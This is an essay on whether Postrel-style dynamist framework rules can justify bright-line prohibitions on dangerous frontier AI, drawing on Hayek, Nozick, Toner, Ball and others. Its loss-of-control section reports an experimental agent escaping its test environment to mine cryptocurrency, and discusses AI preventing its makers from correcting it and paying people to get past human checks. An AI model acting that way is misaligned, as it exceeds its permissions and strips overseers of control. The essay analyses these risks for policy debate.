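# Dynamist Framework Rules and Bright-Line Limits on Dangerous AI

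## What Postrel means by rules for an open-ended society

Framework rules are general, lasting rules that set the conditions under which people may act and join with others, without fixing the result. Contract law, for example, holds people to their promises but lets them decide what to promise. The idea has a long history in liberal political thought, and the American journalist Virginia Postrel wrote a popular version of it in 1998. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because lawmakers and AI companies have proposed firm limits on the most capable systems. Whether such a limit resembles contract law or the detailed regulation that Postrel attacked depends on what she meant by a good rule, which she defined fairly exactly.

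Postrel was editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason* when she published *The Future and Its Enemies*. She argued that the left-right divide explained less and less of American politics, and that people were now divided mainly over what to do about the future. She opens with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate show *Crossfire*. The conservative Pat Buchanan and the anti-technology activist Jeremy Rifkin were seated on opposite sides, but they spent the programme agreeing about the cruelty of the new economy.

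Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean the view that progress comes from decentralised trial and error whose results nobody can foresee. In C-SPAN's interview *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), she complained about readers who took her to think every change good. Her position was that people should be free to try things and other people free to criticise them. Rules were part of the idea from the start. Her own page for the book, *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998), describes the dynamist society as one where creativity and enterprise work "under predictable rules" and produce progress in unpredictable ways. She told Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that dynamism is a form of liberalism that puts learning at the centre, where other forms put justice or freedom.

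Two rather different groups hold the opposing view, stasis. One of them, the reactionaries, values stability and wants to stop or reverse change. Postrel's examples include E. F. Schumacher, whose *Small Is Beautiful* praised peasant societies, and Kirkpatrick Sale, who proposed self-sufficient towns of five to ten thousand people. She thinks few Americans want the whole reactionary programme, but she finds pieces of it in much environmental and nationalist writing.

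Technocrats value control and favour progress provided that somebody plans it. Postrel's emblem for them is Bill Clinton's campaign promise of a bridge to the twenty-first century, because a bridge runs between two known points and nobody can move it once it is built. Technocrats did not appear in the 1990 newspaper article where she first drew the contrast. By the time of the interview with Kabaservice, she regarded them as much the larger group and as the people who had mostly governed liberal democracies for a century. Technocrats also build the boards, permits and reviews that reactionaries then use. Her example is the 1992 moratorium that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, placed on most silicone breast implants. She attributes it partly to the agency's wish for more control and partly to the victory of campaigners who disapproved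 of the product.

These labels describe people, so they are of limited use for judging a law. Frightened sponsors can write a sound general rule, and optimists can write a bad one. A passage on page 112 of the book, which the blogger DBx quotes with approval, is more helpful because it sorts the rules themselves. Reactionaries want rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control outcomes, and dynamists want rules under which people can form new ties and invent new institutions. A sympathetic review from 2000, also titled *The Future and Its Enemies*, describes the contrast as one between "nomocracy", where law defines how people play the game, and "teleocracy", where legislators aim at particular results. Postrel does not use these terms. An outcome-directing rule, in this sense, prescribes a result, product, method or set of winners, or lets an official choose them.

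### The five principles

The chapter on rules was the longest in the book and among the hardest to write, Postrel told C-SPAN. She adapted it as a magazine article, Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, where she lists five features. Dynamist rules:

1. let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. permit commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable;
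4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. set a framework inside which people can build competing sets of more specific rules.

Postrel made her list by looking for what underlying rules have in common across markets, science, computer programs that evolve by simulated selection, and buildings that adapt well to new uses. Her "rules" therefore include technical protocols and company policies as well as statutes. The method is informal, and it is biased because she compared only systems that had survived their own mistakes. She also cautions that one must understand a particular system before fully applying the patterns to it, a point her admirers tend to leave out.

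The principle about knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom Postrel calls dynamism's most important philosopher. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, that much of it is hard to put into words, and that markets transmit it like a telecommunications system. No authority can collect it all, so a rule that dictates decisions in detail will dictate some wrong ones. Postrel's example is the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon, who moved to New York in 1966. State regulators required him to pass a test in finger waving, reverse pincurling and a cut that thins the hair, techniques he had built his career on abandoning. He refused, and eventually got the regulators to promise to change the test.

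Postrel uses Sassoon's dispute with New York's cosmetology department to argue against the lawyer Philip Howard's proposal to let officials apply regulations with common sense. The head of the department thought Sassoon's haircuts offended common sense, so he would have refused Sassoon even with that discretion. Postrel concludes that people need general rules they can rely on in advance, because an official with discretion still lacks the hairdresser's knowledge and the customer's taste.

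Generic units are easiest to see in freight. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or dolls, and cranes, trucks and ships handle it the same way. Postrel compares it to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols computers use to exchange data, a comparison she takes from Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon's history of the internet. The protocols govern how small packets of data travel between otherwise incompatible networks, whatever the packets contain. The engineers deliberately kept each protocol simple and narrow so that others could join it to things nobody had thought of yet, and the people who built the web and its successors didn't need the engineers' permission.

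The contracting party is the legal equivalent of the packet. Postrel relies here on the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose phrase "simple rules for a complex world" she adopts. Epstein describes contract law in terms of A and B, who have no age, race, sex or occupation. Hayek had made a related point about the state, that the private law of the nineteenth century was general, while an agency that issues permits has to decide case by case. In *Free Markets Under Siege*, Epstein credits Hayek with ending the belief that planners could rig the rules of the game to reach an ideal mix of goods.

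Postrel contrasts generic units with fixed categories, such as rules that keep offices out of homes or mobile calls off spectrum assigned to AM radio. Her most serious example is the segregated railway. Southern railroads sold first-class tickets to black passengers on the same terms as anyone else until legislatures required separate cars. In the C-SPAN interview, she gives a smaller example, the television ratings that Congress wanted a chip in every set to read. Everyone in the debate named *Schindler's List* as the violent film that the system should not block, but she said it became the first programme on network television to carry the rating that would have blocked it for children and teenagers.

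Postrel's principle about commitments emphasizes security more than freedom. The economist Hernando de Soto and his researchers tried to comply with every law needed to open a small garment factory in Lima, and found that it took 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231, or thirty-two times the monthly minimum living wage. That finding would fit equally well under the principle about knowledge, but another bears more directly on commitment. Enormous numbers of poor Peruvians worked outside the law, and its absence hurt them as well. Without title to their land, they could not mortgage it or safely rent out a room. De Soto imagines that he has a button-making machine, a friend has customers, and they plan to go into business on a 60–40 split. Neither can enforce the deal, so the friend picks a relative who makes worse buttons. Postrel concludes that it is equally wrong to presume that people cannot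 make their own arrangements and to suppose that every arrangement enforces itself.

This principle is less neutral than it looks. Postrel uses it to object to the federal law that stopped universities from enforcing mandatory retirement, because professors had accepted retirement along with tenure. She also uses it to object when authorities disregard same-sex couples' commitments. A reader who thinks legislatures may sometimes override a private bargain, such as when one side had little choice, can accept her account of why lasting commitments matter and still reject some of the ways she applies the principle.

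For Postrel, people can criticize a product by saying it is bad or by offering a better one, so she counts competition as criticism by example. Toyota learned in 1970 that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Toyota beat that time after six months and eventually cut the job to three minutes, which American carmakers then had to match. Postrel draws on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who described new firms and investments as economic experiments. In his account, many separate people decide on investments, they gain heavily if right and lose heavily if wrong, and none has the power to stop at least some others from proving them wrong. Postrel adds that nobody should be able to experiment while sheltered from failure, which is an argument against subsidies and bailouts as much as against bans.

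The last principle, about nested rules, explains why Postrel accepts some rigid rules despite disliking rigid regulation. McDonald's wants its french fries to be the same everywhere, so it doesn't let franchisees experiment with them. Postrel doesn't object because customers can go to another restaurant. She accepts a nested rule if people can leave it or set up a competing one.

Her fullest example comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage commons, resources that many people use and nobody owns. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were overfishing their waters and sometimes fighting over the best places. After more than ten years of experiments, their cooperative settled on a scheme that gives each boat two turns at each site over the year and spaces the sites so that no boat blocks its neighbour's nets. Anyone who takes a good site out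 of turn encounters the boat assigned to it. The cooperative designed the scheme itself. National law permitted local cooperatives to make such arrangements, and local officials accept the list of assignments every year. Ostrom doubted that central officials could have written the scheme without employing people to fish there for a long period.

The writer Stewart Brand uses buildings to show how such layers fit together. A building has six layers: site, structure, skin, services, interior plan and furniture. Each changes faster than the one before it. Good buildings keep the layers separate, so that a plumber need not break the foundation. Postrel wants law to be like the site and structure, which change slowly, and therefore to be extremely general.

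### Precise rules and general rules

Discussions of AI limits rely on a legal distinction between bright lines and standards, which Postrel does not draw in these terms. A bright line, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, is a limit precise enough that one can tell whether somebody crossed it without weighing the circumstances. A standard, such as "reasonable care" or "drive safely for the conditions", is a legal test whose content courts or officials settle case by case, usually after the act. Drivers know in advance what a speed limit requires, but the number will sometimes be wrong for the road they are on. A standard can fit any road, but drivers may not learn what it required until they are in court.

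In Postrel's own cases, a rule's precision and its generality vary independently, so her general rules are not the same as standards, and her love of predictability does not commit her to bright lines. The limit of two turns per boat per site is a bright line, and it is a nested rule that the people affected wrote for themselves. The New York hairdressing test was also quite precise, but it prescribed a method. Howard's common sense is a very open-textured test, and Postrel rejects it. She does say that clearer rules produce fewer conflicts and that people keep promises more reliably when they understand what they promised, which is an argument for precision at the foundations. But she also dislikes categories that lawmakers write as if they would never change, and a precise line has to be drawn around some category.

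The tension is sharp for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write prose, produce computer code and answer questions across many subjects, and other firms can build products on it that its makers never planned. In that respect it resembles Postrel's containers and packets. A precise limit on frontier AI therefore affects the many other activities that depend on these models. It also has to identify them by a fixed criterion, even though a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

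### What the principles leave open

Postrel's framework presupposes a working state. She notes that terror kept the segregated South from changing because the authorities did not control it, that the historical Luddites failed in part because British authorities enforced the law against their violence, and that Salman Rushdie survived in part because the British government protected him. De Soto's account of Lima shows what happens when nobody secures property. She told Kabaservice that she is not an anarchist and that even at her most libertarian she never aimed to destroy the state. So a prohibition does not in itself violate dynamism. Laws against assault and theft are prohibitions, and the five principles depend on them.

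Postrel's rules cover intended violence and broken promises well, but her Reason article does not discuss experiments that go wrong and injure people who had no part in them, let alone experiments that could kill large numbers of people. She opens with twelve safety rules recited by her seven-year-old niece, and remarks that a person may break such rules and bear the consequences. That is true of eating old mayonnaise, but when a person breaks the sixth rule, which forbids leaving a thumbtack where someone will sit on it, someone else bears the consequences.

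The safety disputes in the book's first chapter follow the same pattern. Postrel criticises regulators who required air bags for everyone, some of which then injured children and small adults, and who would not let frightened owners disconnect them without a medical reason. She also criticises the FDA for restricting breast implants on the principle that manufacturers must show safety, when she says there was no evidence of serious harm. In each dispute, the danger falls mainly on the person who wants to choose, or on that person's family. Her argument that officials cannot know how much risk a stranger would accept is strong in these cases. It is much weaker when somebody else chooses the risk a stranger bears, because the person choosing does not know how much the stranger would accept either.

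Two of her examples come closer to the problem. The Alanya fishers, who had no contract with one another, were harming each other until they made rules that stopped it. But the people who suffered from overfishing also wrote the rules, and the damage built up over seasons, which gave them a decade to experiment. The second example is Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built in 1985 for owners of an early home computer. Its residents could hold parties, found religions and run newspapers, but they could not create new kinds of object, because that meant running their code on other people's machines, and the designers could not trust strangers that far. Morningstar considered this Habitat's great weakness. He later worked on software that would let strangers add things safely, under the slogan "cooperation without vulnerability". The restriction stood until such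 software existed, and Postrel does not say that it should have been lifted sooner.

Rosenberg's condition that people lose heavily when they are wrong gives an experimenter reason to take care, but only up to the limit of his own investment, which may be unrelated to the damage done to others. Catastrophic harm ranges from harm too large for those who caused it to compensate to harm from which a society could not recover, so by definition it exceeds that limit.

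In the book's introduction, Postrel asks whether we consider mistakes "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation", and uses the answer to distinguish stasists from dynamists. For haircuts, paper towels and most software, the second answer is right. But as a general test of outlook, the question confuses a person's temperament with a fact about the activity, since whether a mistake can be corrected doesn't depend on who is judging it. Her five principles describe how a society learns from errors it survives, but they don't settle when the danger of an error it might not survive justifies a general prohibition.

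## When a danger justifies a general prohibition

A rule can have the right form and still forbid something that people should be free to do. Judging a limit on AI therefore starts with the danger, and with whether a framework that protects persons and property may forbid the activity before anyone is hurt. Such a framework can clearly forbid assault. It clearly should not forbid bad haircuts, because the customer can go elsewhere and the hair grows back. The worst dangers that people attribute to frontier AI are harder to judge because they would fall on strangers, the people who caused them might intend no harm, and they have not happened yet. Friedrich Hayek and the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whom opponents of regulation often cite, both accepted some prohibitions of this sort, for different reasons.

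### Hayek on poisons

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) attacked central planning, by which he meant an authority directing all economic activity according to a single plan. He objected to governments controlling the price or quantity of a good because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances and no longer guide people reliably. He took a milder view of restrictions on production methods, which raise costs but need not damage competition if they affect all potential producers equally and the government does not use them to control prices and quantities indirectly. His examples include bans on certain poisonous substances, requirements for special precautions in their use, limits on working hours and sanitary requirements. He called such measures "fully compatible with the preservation of competition" and thought the only remaining question was whether the gains in the particular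 case exceed the social costs.

Equality here has to mean that the same rule binds everyone. Hayek can hardly have meant to rule out a ban on a poison because it falls hardest on the manufacturer who uses it. A law against selling a model that gives strangers working instructions for a nerve agent would meet his condition if it applied to every company, but not if it exempted three named ones.

Hayek also thought that competition works properly only where an owner suffers for the damage his property does to others. Sometimes nobody can effectively charge him for it, as with factory smoke, deforestation and some methods of farming. Hayek wrote that direct regulation has to replace the price mechanism in these cases, but that this is no reason to suppress competition where it can function. His argument therefore permits prohibitions in general, but it gives little help with the cost test when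 the harm has never occurred, because legislators then have no victims to count, as they usually do when they ban a poison.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), started from individual rights and argued for a state that does little more than protect them. He described a person's rights as a boundary and asked why a society should not let people cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning just enough to leave the victim no worse off.

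One of his answers concerns the price. Suppose a developer would pay up to $500 to use a neighbour's land, and the neighbour would accept $200. Any price between the two benefits both, and they can bargain over it. If the developer may instead take the land and pay compensation, he always pays $200 and keeps the whole gain.

Another answer is that some acts cause fear that compensation doesn't cover. If a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid, even though someone who slips outside a house, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may seem lucky. Everyone who might be a victim shares this fear, but the attacker compensates only the people he attacks. Nozick concluded that assault has a public component that payment to the victim cannot remove. People would not dread losing the use of a car in the same way if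 they knew they would be fully compensated.

He also saw that no payment can compensate for some injuries. A rule that permits them only if the victim is compensated in effect forbids them. And even when compensation is possible, a person about to risk causing an injury may not know whether he could afford to pay.

Nozick did not want to punish every crossing without consent, however. People would then live in fear of punishment for accidents, and asking permission is often impossible because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his position using the legal distinction between liability rules, which let others act if they pay compensation, and property rules, which require them to obtain consent first. Nozick starts from liability rules, but where compensation is impossible or very difficult,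 a property rule in effect protects the claim. The entry points out that this fits badly with his later chapters, which treat rights as protecting choices that nobody may override by paying. On either reading, nobody may inflict an uncompensable harm on people who have not agreed to it.

But most dangerous activities only risk such a harm. Each act may carry too small a chance of harm to frighten anyone, even though many such acts together are quite dangerous. Nozick thought banning all of them would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without harm. A society might allow mining and railways because they are valuable, but forbid compulsory Russian roulette that exposes passers-by to the same risk. Nozick had no account of how people without a central authority could make such decisions, and he admitted that he had not yet arrived at a precise principle.

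He did consider letting the permitted probability fall as the harm gets worse. If the limit is a fixed product of probability and harm, a harm a thousand times worse becomes impermissible at a thousandth of the probability. The awkward result is that when the harm is limitless, no probability above zero is small enough to be permitted.

Nozick thought that people restricted by a prohibition could be owed compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he allowed the dominant protective agency, his forerunner of the state, to stop people from enforcing their own rights because of the risk to everyone nearby, but required it to compensate them. By the same reasoning, a government that stopped a careful laboratory because the whole category of work was dangerous might owe the laboratory something. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath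 of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger justification of the state fails at every step. But Nozick's points about fear and about injuries that no payment can repair do not depend on that justification.

### Errors that nobody can learn from

Toyota could learn from its slow presses because the company was still there to change them, but people can't learn this way from an error that kills everyone who could learn from it or leaves the survivors without the freedom to try anything else.

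Small risks of this kind add up quickly. Suppose people run a series of independent experiments, each of which has the same probability p of ending the process for good. The chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, a single experiment is 99.9% safe, and many people would accept that risk for a valuable result. But the chance of getting through 100 experiments is about 90%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Disaster is then more likely than not, even though no single experimenter took a risk that most people would call reckless.

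How many experiments a prohibition must block depends on whether anyone can tell the dangerous ones apart. If 1,000 experiments each carry a 0.1% chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving them all is about 37%, and the only way to raise it to 90% is to run about 105 and give up the rest. If instead ten experiments each carry a 10% chance and the other 990 are harmless, the chance of surviving them all is about 35%, but a rule against those ten removes the danger and gives up only 1% of the experiments. Hayek's cost test therefore depends largely on whether lawmakers can describe what they want to forbid.

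The model is crude because it leaves out how people's behavior changes the risk. They learn from near misses, which makes later experiments safer, and they cut corners when they race each other, which makes experiments more dangerous. More importantly, nobody knows p. Suppose it is equally likely that all the experiments are harmless or that each carries a 0.2% risk. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of getting through 1,000 experiments rises from 37% to about 57%, because in half the cases there is no danger. Someone who suspects there is no danger should therefore be less alarmed than the simple formula suggests, but should still be worried.

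A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each experiment had a 0.1% chance of causing disaster, 100 experiments would pass without one about nine times in ten, but they would still do so more than a third of the time if the chance were 1%. Also, only survivors can inspect the record, so it could never include a disaster that killed everyone.

### Bostrom's urn and Toner's reply

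The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies are white or grey balls, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention exists.

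Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, quotes this passage as an example of stasis in AI safety thinking. Toner works on AI policy and was on OpenAI's board when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. She applies Postrel's dynamism to the whole AI safety debate, and she calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk. She grants that it may be meant to explore possibilities rather than to offer sincere prescriptions. But she thinks its tone, which suggests that only top-down control can handle a sufficiently dangerous technology, has spread through much of the AI safety community.

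Critics of the paper are often asked what they would do about black balls instead. Toner answers in a footnote that if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished anyway. She also complains that much AI safety thinking focuses on remedies for black balls and neglects the damage those remedies do in worlds without any. She thinks there may be some pure black balls but probably also many dark grey ones, whose danger depends on how the surrounding society is organised. Treating all the grey ones as black would be a mistake.

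She barely argues her first point, and it does not follow from the arithmetic, in which a rule that identifies the ten dangerous experiments saves everyone. Her second point is much better, because a worldwide surveillance system does harm whether or not the urn contains a black ball. Once in place it may be very hard to remove, so the remedy can also be an irrecoverable error. James Broughel makes a related point in *Rules for Robots* (2023), that a global totalitarian regime would itself be a form of existential threat.

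Toner writes that catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended, could end dynamism. People therefore have to deal with these dangers, but she argues that they will not have succeeded if they do it by massively concentrating power. She also sees it as implicit in Postrel that people themselves must be able to take part, so an economy full of AI invention would not count as dynamism if humans were dead or disempowered.

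Dynamism also depends on conditions that very fast change can destroy, even if nobody dies. Lasting commitments and competing sets of nested rules are useful only if circumstances stay stable long enough for people to discover which ones work. The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years to do this. People cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly under rules they understand. Cooperation becomes difficult when the stakes and the available moves keep changing, because nobody can tell which agreements are worth keeping. Similarly, a species needs some mutation to adapt, but too high a rate destroys more than selection can preserve.

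This argument is a better reason for caution than for a ban. The shipping container upset settled arrangements in ports around the world, and a general rule against such disruption would be the reactionary programme that Postrel opposed. The argument supports a prohibition only where a technology threatens people's ability to make agreements, criticise each other and try something else. Even then, somebody has to identify the act the law should forbid.

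### The sceptics

Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, says existential risks might call for bans, strict licensing or audits. But he says advocates of such measures would first have to show that widespread and irreversible harm could occur, and that it is relatively likely under certain conditions.

Broughel also warns against "Pascal's mugging", named after a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However small the chance that he is honest, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Broughel sees a similar problem in cost-benefit analysis of existential risk, where almost any cost can appear worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity. Nozick's account has the same problem, because if the harm is unlimited, no probability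 is small enough for the risk to be allowed.

If 0.1% is a serious estimate of the risk from each experiment, objecting to the 1,000 experiments is not a case of Pascal's mugging. The series then has a 63% chance of causing disaster, which is objectionable even if the stake is finite. If the risk per experiment is instead one in a billion, the series carries a risk of about one in a million, and the case for prohibition rests almost entirely on the size of the stake. Broughel's own standard is too permissive when applied to one experiment at a time. A 0.1% risk is not "relatively likely", so a regulator would approve all thousand. The test makes sense only when applied to everything the rule would cover over the years it is in force.

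If a harm has never happened, there are no past cases to count, so the evidence that it is likely has to be about the mechanism. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, gave an example on the podcast 80,000 Hours. It is almost mathematically certain that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break existing cryptography, so governments and companies have begun to replace that cryptography before anyone has built such a computer. Ball generally prefers governments to react rather than anticipate, but he makes an exception here because both the threat and the solution are well defined. He also makes an exception for parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity, although he says their problems are more diffuse.

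Ball objects to more ambitious measures because "regulation invites path dependency". He fears that governments will lock society into a poor arrangement and bring about the world they wanted to avoid. For example, open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, might prevent a few companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and rules written against another danger could destroy them. Yet he admits that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. He is also unsure whether future models will learn continuously by altering themselves or will only work with more text at once, and he thinks the two would call for quite different governance. He considers even 60% or 70% confidence in a forecast too little to justify imposing its consequences on everyone.

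The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the situation will always be changing, so there will never be a moment of clarity, and that governments that wait may have no time left to build anything. He added that passing rules slightly early would let people see how they work and revise them. Ball himself opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but supported its milder successor, SB 53, after OpenAI's first reasoning model persuaded him that some capabilities were much closer than he had thought.

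Lock-in is a serious objection to a new agency with wide powers or to worldwide surveillance, but a weaker one to a narrow prohibition that a legislature can repeal. An irrecoverable disaster is also a form of lock-in, so any comparison has to count the lock-in from disaster as well as from regulation.

Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a 2026 reply to one of Ball's essays, the blogger Alon argues that supporters of precaution need not be certain of catastrophe, and that those who want to go ahead should be reasonably confident it will not happen. The FDA restricted breast implants on the same general principle. The principle is easier to defend when the risk falls on people who had no say and when no later payment could compensate for the harm. It still needs a limit, because nobody can prove that any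 new activity is safe. One reasonable limit is to apply it only where there is a credible mechanism of harm.

### Sorting the dangers

These arguments suggest dividing dangers by what people can do after the harm:

1. *Compensable harm.* Whoever causes it can pay enough to leave the victims no worse off. The law can usually wait for the harm and then make him pay, except where people would live in fear of the act anyway, as they would with assault.
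2. *Harm too large to compensate, but survivable.* Payment cannot undo it, because the victims are dead or the damages exceed a firm's assets. Lawmakers may therefore forbid the activity beforehand, but they can still learn from events and correct the rule.
3. *Irrecoverable harm.* Nobody is left in a position to correct the error. A prohibition has to come before the disaster that would prove it necessary, so it has to rest on a lower probability and on evidence about the mechanism.

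Leaded petrol shows why surviving an error is only a modest comfort. Alon describes how manufacturers began adding lead to fuel in the 1920s. After workers at the plants went mad and died, scientists hired by the manufacturers called the levels safe. Industry harassed Clair Patterson, who published findings on lead contamination, and American regulators did not begin to phase out the additive until the 1970s. By then lead had accumulated in the blood of hundreds of millions of people. Society took about fifty years to correct the mistake, partly because the people who profited from it obstructed the criticism on which correction depends.

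Help with biological weapons can cause harm too large to compensate. Ball, who dislikes most proposed AI regulation, mocks the idea of dealing with a pandemic by making the terrorist liable, and he thinks AI companies have some responsibility to mitigate such well-known dangers. It is less clear whether an engineered pandemic could also be irrecoverable. Toner's point about grey balls applies here, since the death toll would depend on how quickly a country detected the outbreak and produced vaccines. Broughel would add that a ban observed only by careful firms might leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. That is a reason to compare a prohibition with better defences, and perhaps to have both, but the harm would still be too large to compensate.

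Cyberattacks vary more in severity. A company whose records are stolen can often recover its losses, whereas an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could kill people and cause losses far greater than the attacker could repay. Only an unusual chain of failures would make the damage irrecoverable. Defenders also use the methods of attack to find weaknesses in their own systems, so banning knowledge of those methods would weaken defense in a way that banning intrusions would not.

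People disagree most about loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Alon counts it among the irrecoverable harms, as do supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Ball thinks a model turning against humanity is unlikely but possible. In the essay that Alon answers, Ball argues that to take over the world, an AI would need capital, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and a way past many human checks, and would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict. He bases his confidence on the combination of these obstacles.

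Alon replies to each in turn. In March 2026 an experimental agent from researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, escaped its test environment and used other computers to mine cryptocurrency, without human instruction. In 2025 nine engineers at the chipmaker TSMC, Ball's example of a company whose knowledge is hard to extract, were caught photographing confidential process diagrams. These cases show that each obstacle can be overcome separately. Ball could concede this, because they are weaker evidence that one system could overcome them all. But the obstacles are not independent, since a system with money could pay people for secrets and for help in getting around the checks.

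Alon's better argument is against Ball's expectation that people will muddle through. Muddling through works if every failure is recoverable, but a sufficiently capable system might prevent its makers from correcting it, and nobody can be sure of noticing when a system has become that capable. Loss of control would therefore be irrecoverable, though this argument does not settle how likely it is.

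Toner and Ball also describe a slower version of the danger, and a general prohibition would suit it badly. Toner worries that humans will gradually cede the ability to steer their own future. Ball can imagine AI doing nearly all the cognitive work while most people have little to offer one another beyond care, religion or sex. Either outcome might be impossible to reverse, but it would come about through millions of decisions to let a machine do something, each harmless by itself. A general prohibition has to cover an act that people can recognise when they are about to commit it. Nozick had the same trouble with risks that are dangerous only in total.

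## How to test whether a rule sets a framework or directs outcomes

A real danger can justify a prohibition without justifying the particular one that somebody has drafted. A city worried about fires could forbid people to store solvents near a flame, or it could forbid workshops in homes. Either rule would prevent some fires, but the ban on home workshops also settles where people may earn a living. To tell such rules apart, a reader needs questions that the text of a rule and the facts around it can answer. Postrel's five principles yield six, because her principle about generic units applies both to what a rule names and to whom it binds:

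1. Does the rule name an act or a harm, or does it name a product, a method or a market structure?
2. Does it bind everyone alike?
3. Who decides whether somebody has complied, on what knowledge, and with what appeal?
4. Can people predict years ahead how it will apply to them?
5. Can critics and newcomers still prove established firms wrong?
6. May groups build different rules of their own inside it?

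### What counts as evidence

The operative clause and the definitions show what a rule names, but a drafter can describe a method as though it were a harm. It therefore helps to check whether the rule would cover somebody who causes the same harm by a means the drafters had never heard of, and whether it would cover somebody who uses the listed means harmlessly. If the rule misses the harm and catches the harmless use, it names a method. In Reason, Postrel mentions a definition of full-time work as five eight-hour days, which excludes four ten-hour days although both total forty hours. She contrasts such categories with San Francisco at the turn of the twentieth century, where the city laid out regular blocks under strict but general rules, and owners chose their own setbacks and facades and sometimes put a shop on the ground floor.

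Some rules name a product because nobody can measure the harm directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Using such a proxy doesn't necessarily make a rule bad. If crossing the threshold only triggers closer review, officials can correct a bad proxy, but under a flat prohibition they have no occasion to do so.

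Unequal treatment usually appears in exemptions, size limits and clauses that spare existing firms. Reviewers should also check whether the government has exempted itself. Even a rule that applies the same wording to everyone can burden small parties more. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms of every size to verify their users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Evidence on equality should therefore include the cost of compliance for the smallest party the rule binds.

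To see who decides under a rule, a reader should look for the official or body with the power, the test they must apply, the evidence they must consider and the court that hears an appeal. The procedure matters as much as who holds the power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency licensing AI models would ordinarily have to publish its criteria and invite comments before they took effect. But the statute that imposes this duty exempts rules on military or foreign affairs and rules issued in an emergency. AI licensing could foreseeably fall under any of these exemptions, so a bill that appears to guarantee public comment may not do so.

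A reader can test a rule's predictability by giving its text to two lawyers separately and asking each whether a particular act would be lawful five years from now. If they disagree, the rule is not very predictable. The reader should also find out who can change the definitions and how quickly, and whether anyone enforces the rule, since people cannot rely on one that others break freely. Postrel reports that some Russian firms, unable to count on Russian law, wrote contracts for payment in natural gas, to be delivered in Germany, so that German law would govern the contracts.

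Whether a rule leaves room for criticism can be judged partly by whether outsiders may examine a product, publish what they find and sell a rival, and whether incumbents write the requirements that newcomers must meet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling the pace of frontier AI, proposes requirements that scale with a model's capability, and supervisory services that smaller developers can share. It concedes that these measures would narrow the gap between smaller developers and their larger rivals but not close it, and holds that the laboratories being judged must not write the rules.

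A rule leaves room for nested rules if it requires a result and lets people choose how to reach it, or if it accepts equivalents to a listed method. Postrel's example is the law of property, contract and free inquiry, which supports both the fundamentalist Bob Jones University and freewheeling Berkeley. Students who dislike one can go to the other. But the freedom to leave doesn't protect a stranger whom somebody else's experiment might kill. For such dangers, groups can reasonably differ in how they prevent the harm, or be stricter than the law, but they can't opt out of preventing it.

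The answers can't simply be added up, because some matter more than others. A law against training any AI model would bind everyone, leave officials almost no discretion and be extremely easy to predict, but it would also end the activity. Since crude rules can easily be equal and predictable, it is more useful to look at what a rule names and how much freedom it leaves within its limits. A single statute can contain both kinds of rule, so it is usually better to judge it clause by clause.

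### Precision is a separate matter

A bright-line rule can direct an outcome where a vaguer rule would leave people more freedom. A ban on offices in homes is a bright line. It stops an accountant from seeing one client a week at his kitchen table, but it doesn't stop his neighbour from testing model aircraft engines all night. A much vaguer duty to take reasonable care not to disturb or endanger the neighbours would let the accountant carry on and would stop the engine tests.

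A vague rule can also take freedom away. From 1995, Montana required daytime drivers only to keep to a reasonable and prudent speed. A driver ticketed at 85 miles an hour appealed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the law because an ordinary motorist could not tell from it which speeds were illegal, and Montana went back to a numerical limit.

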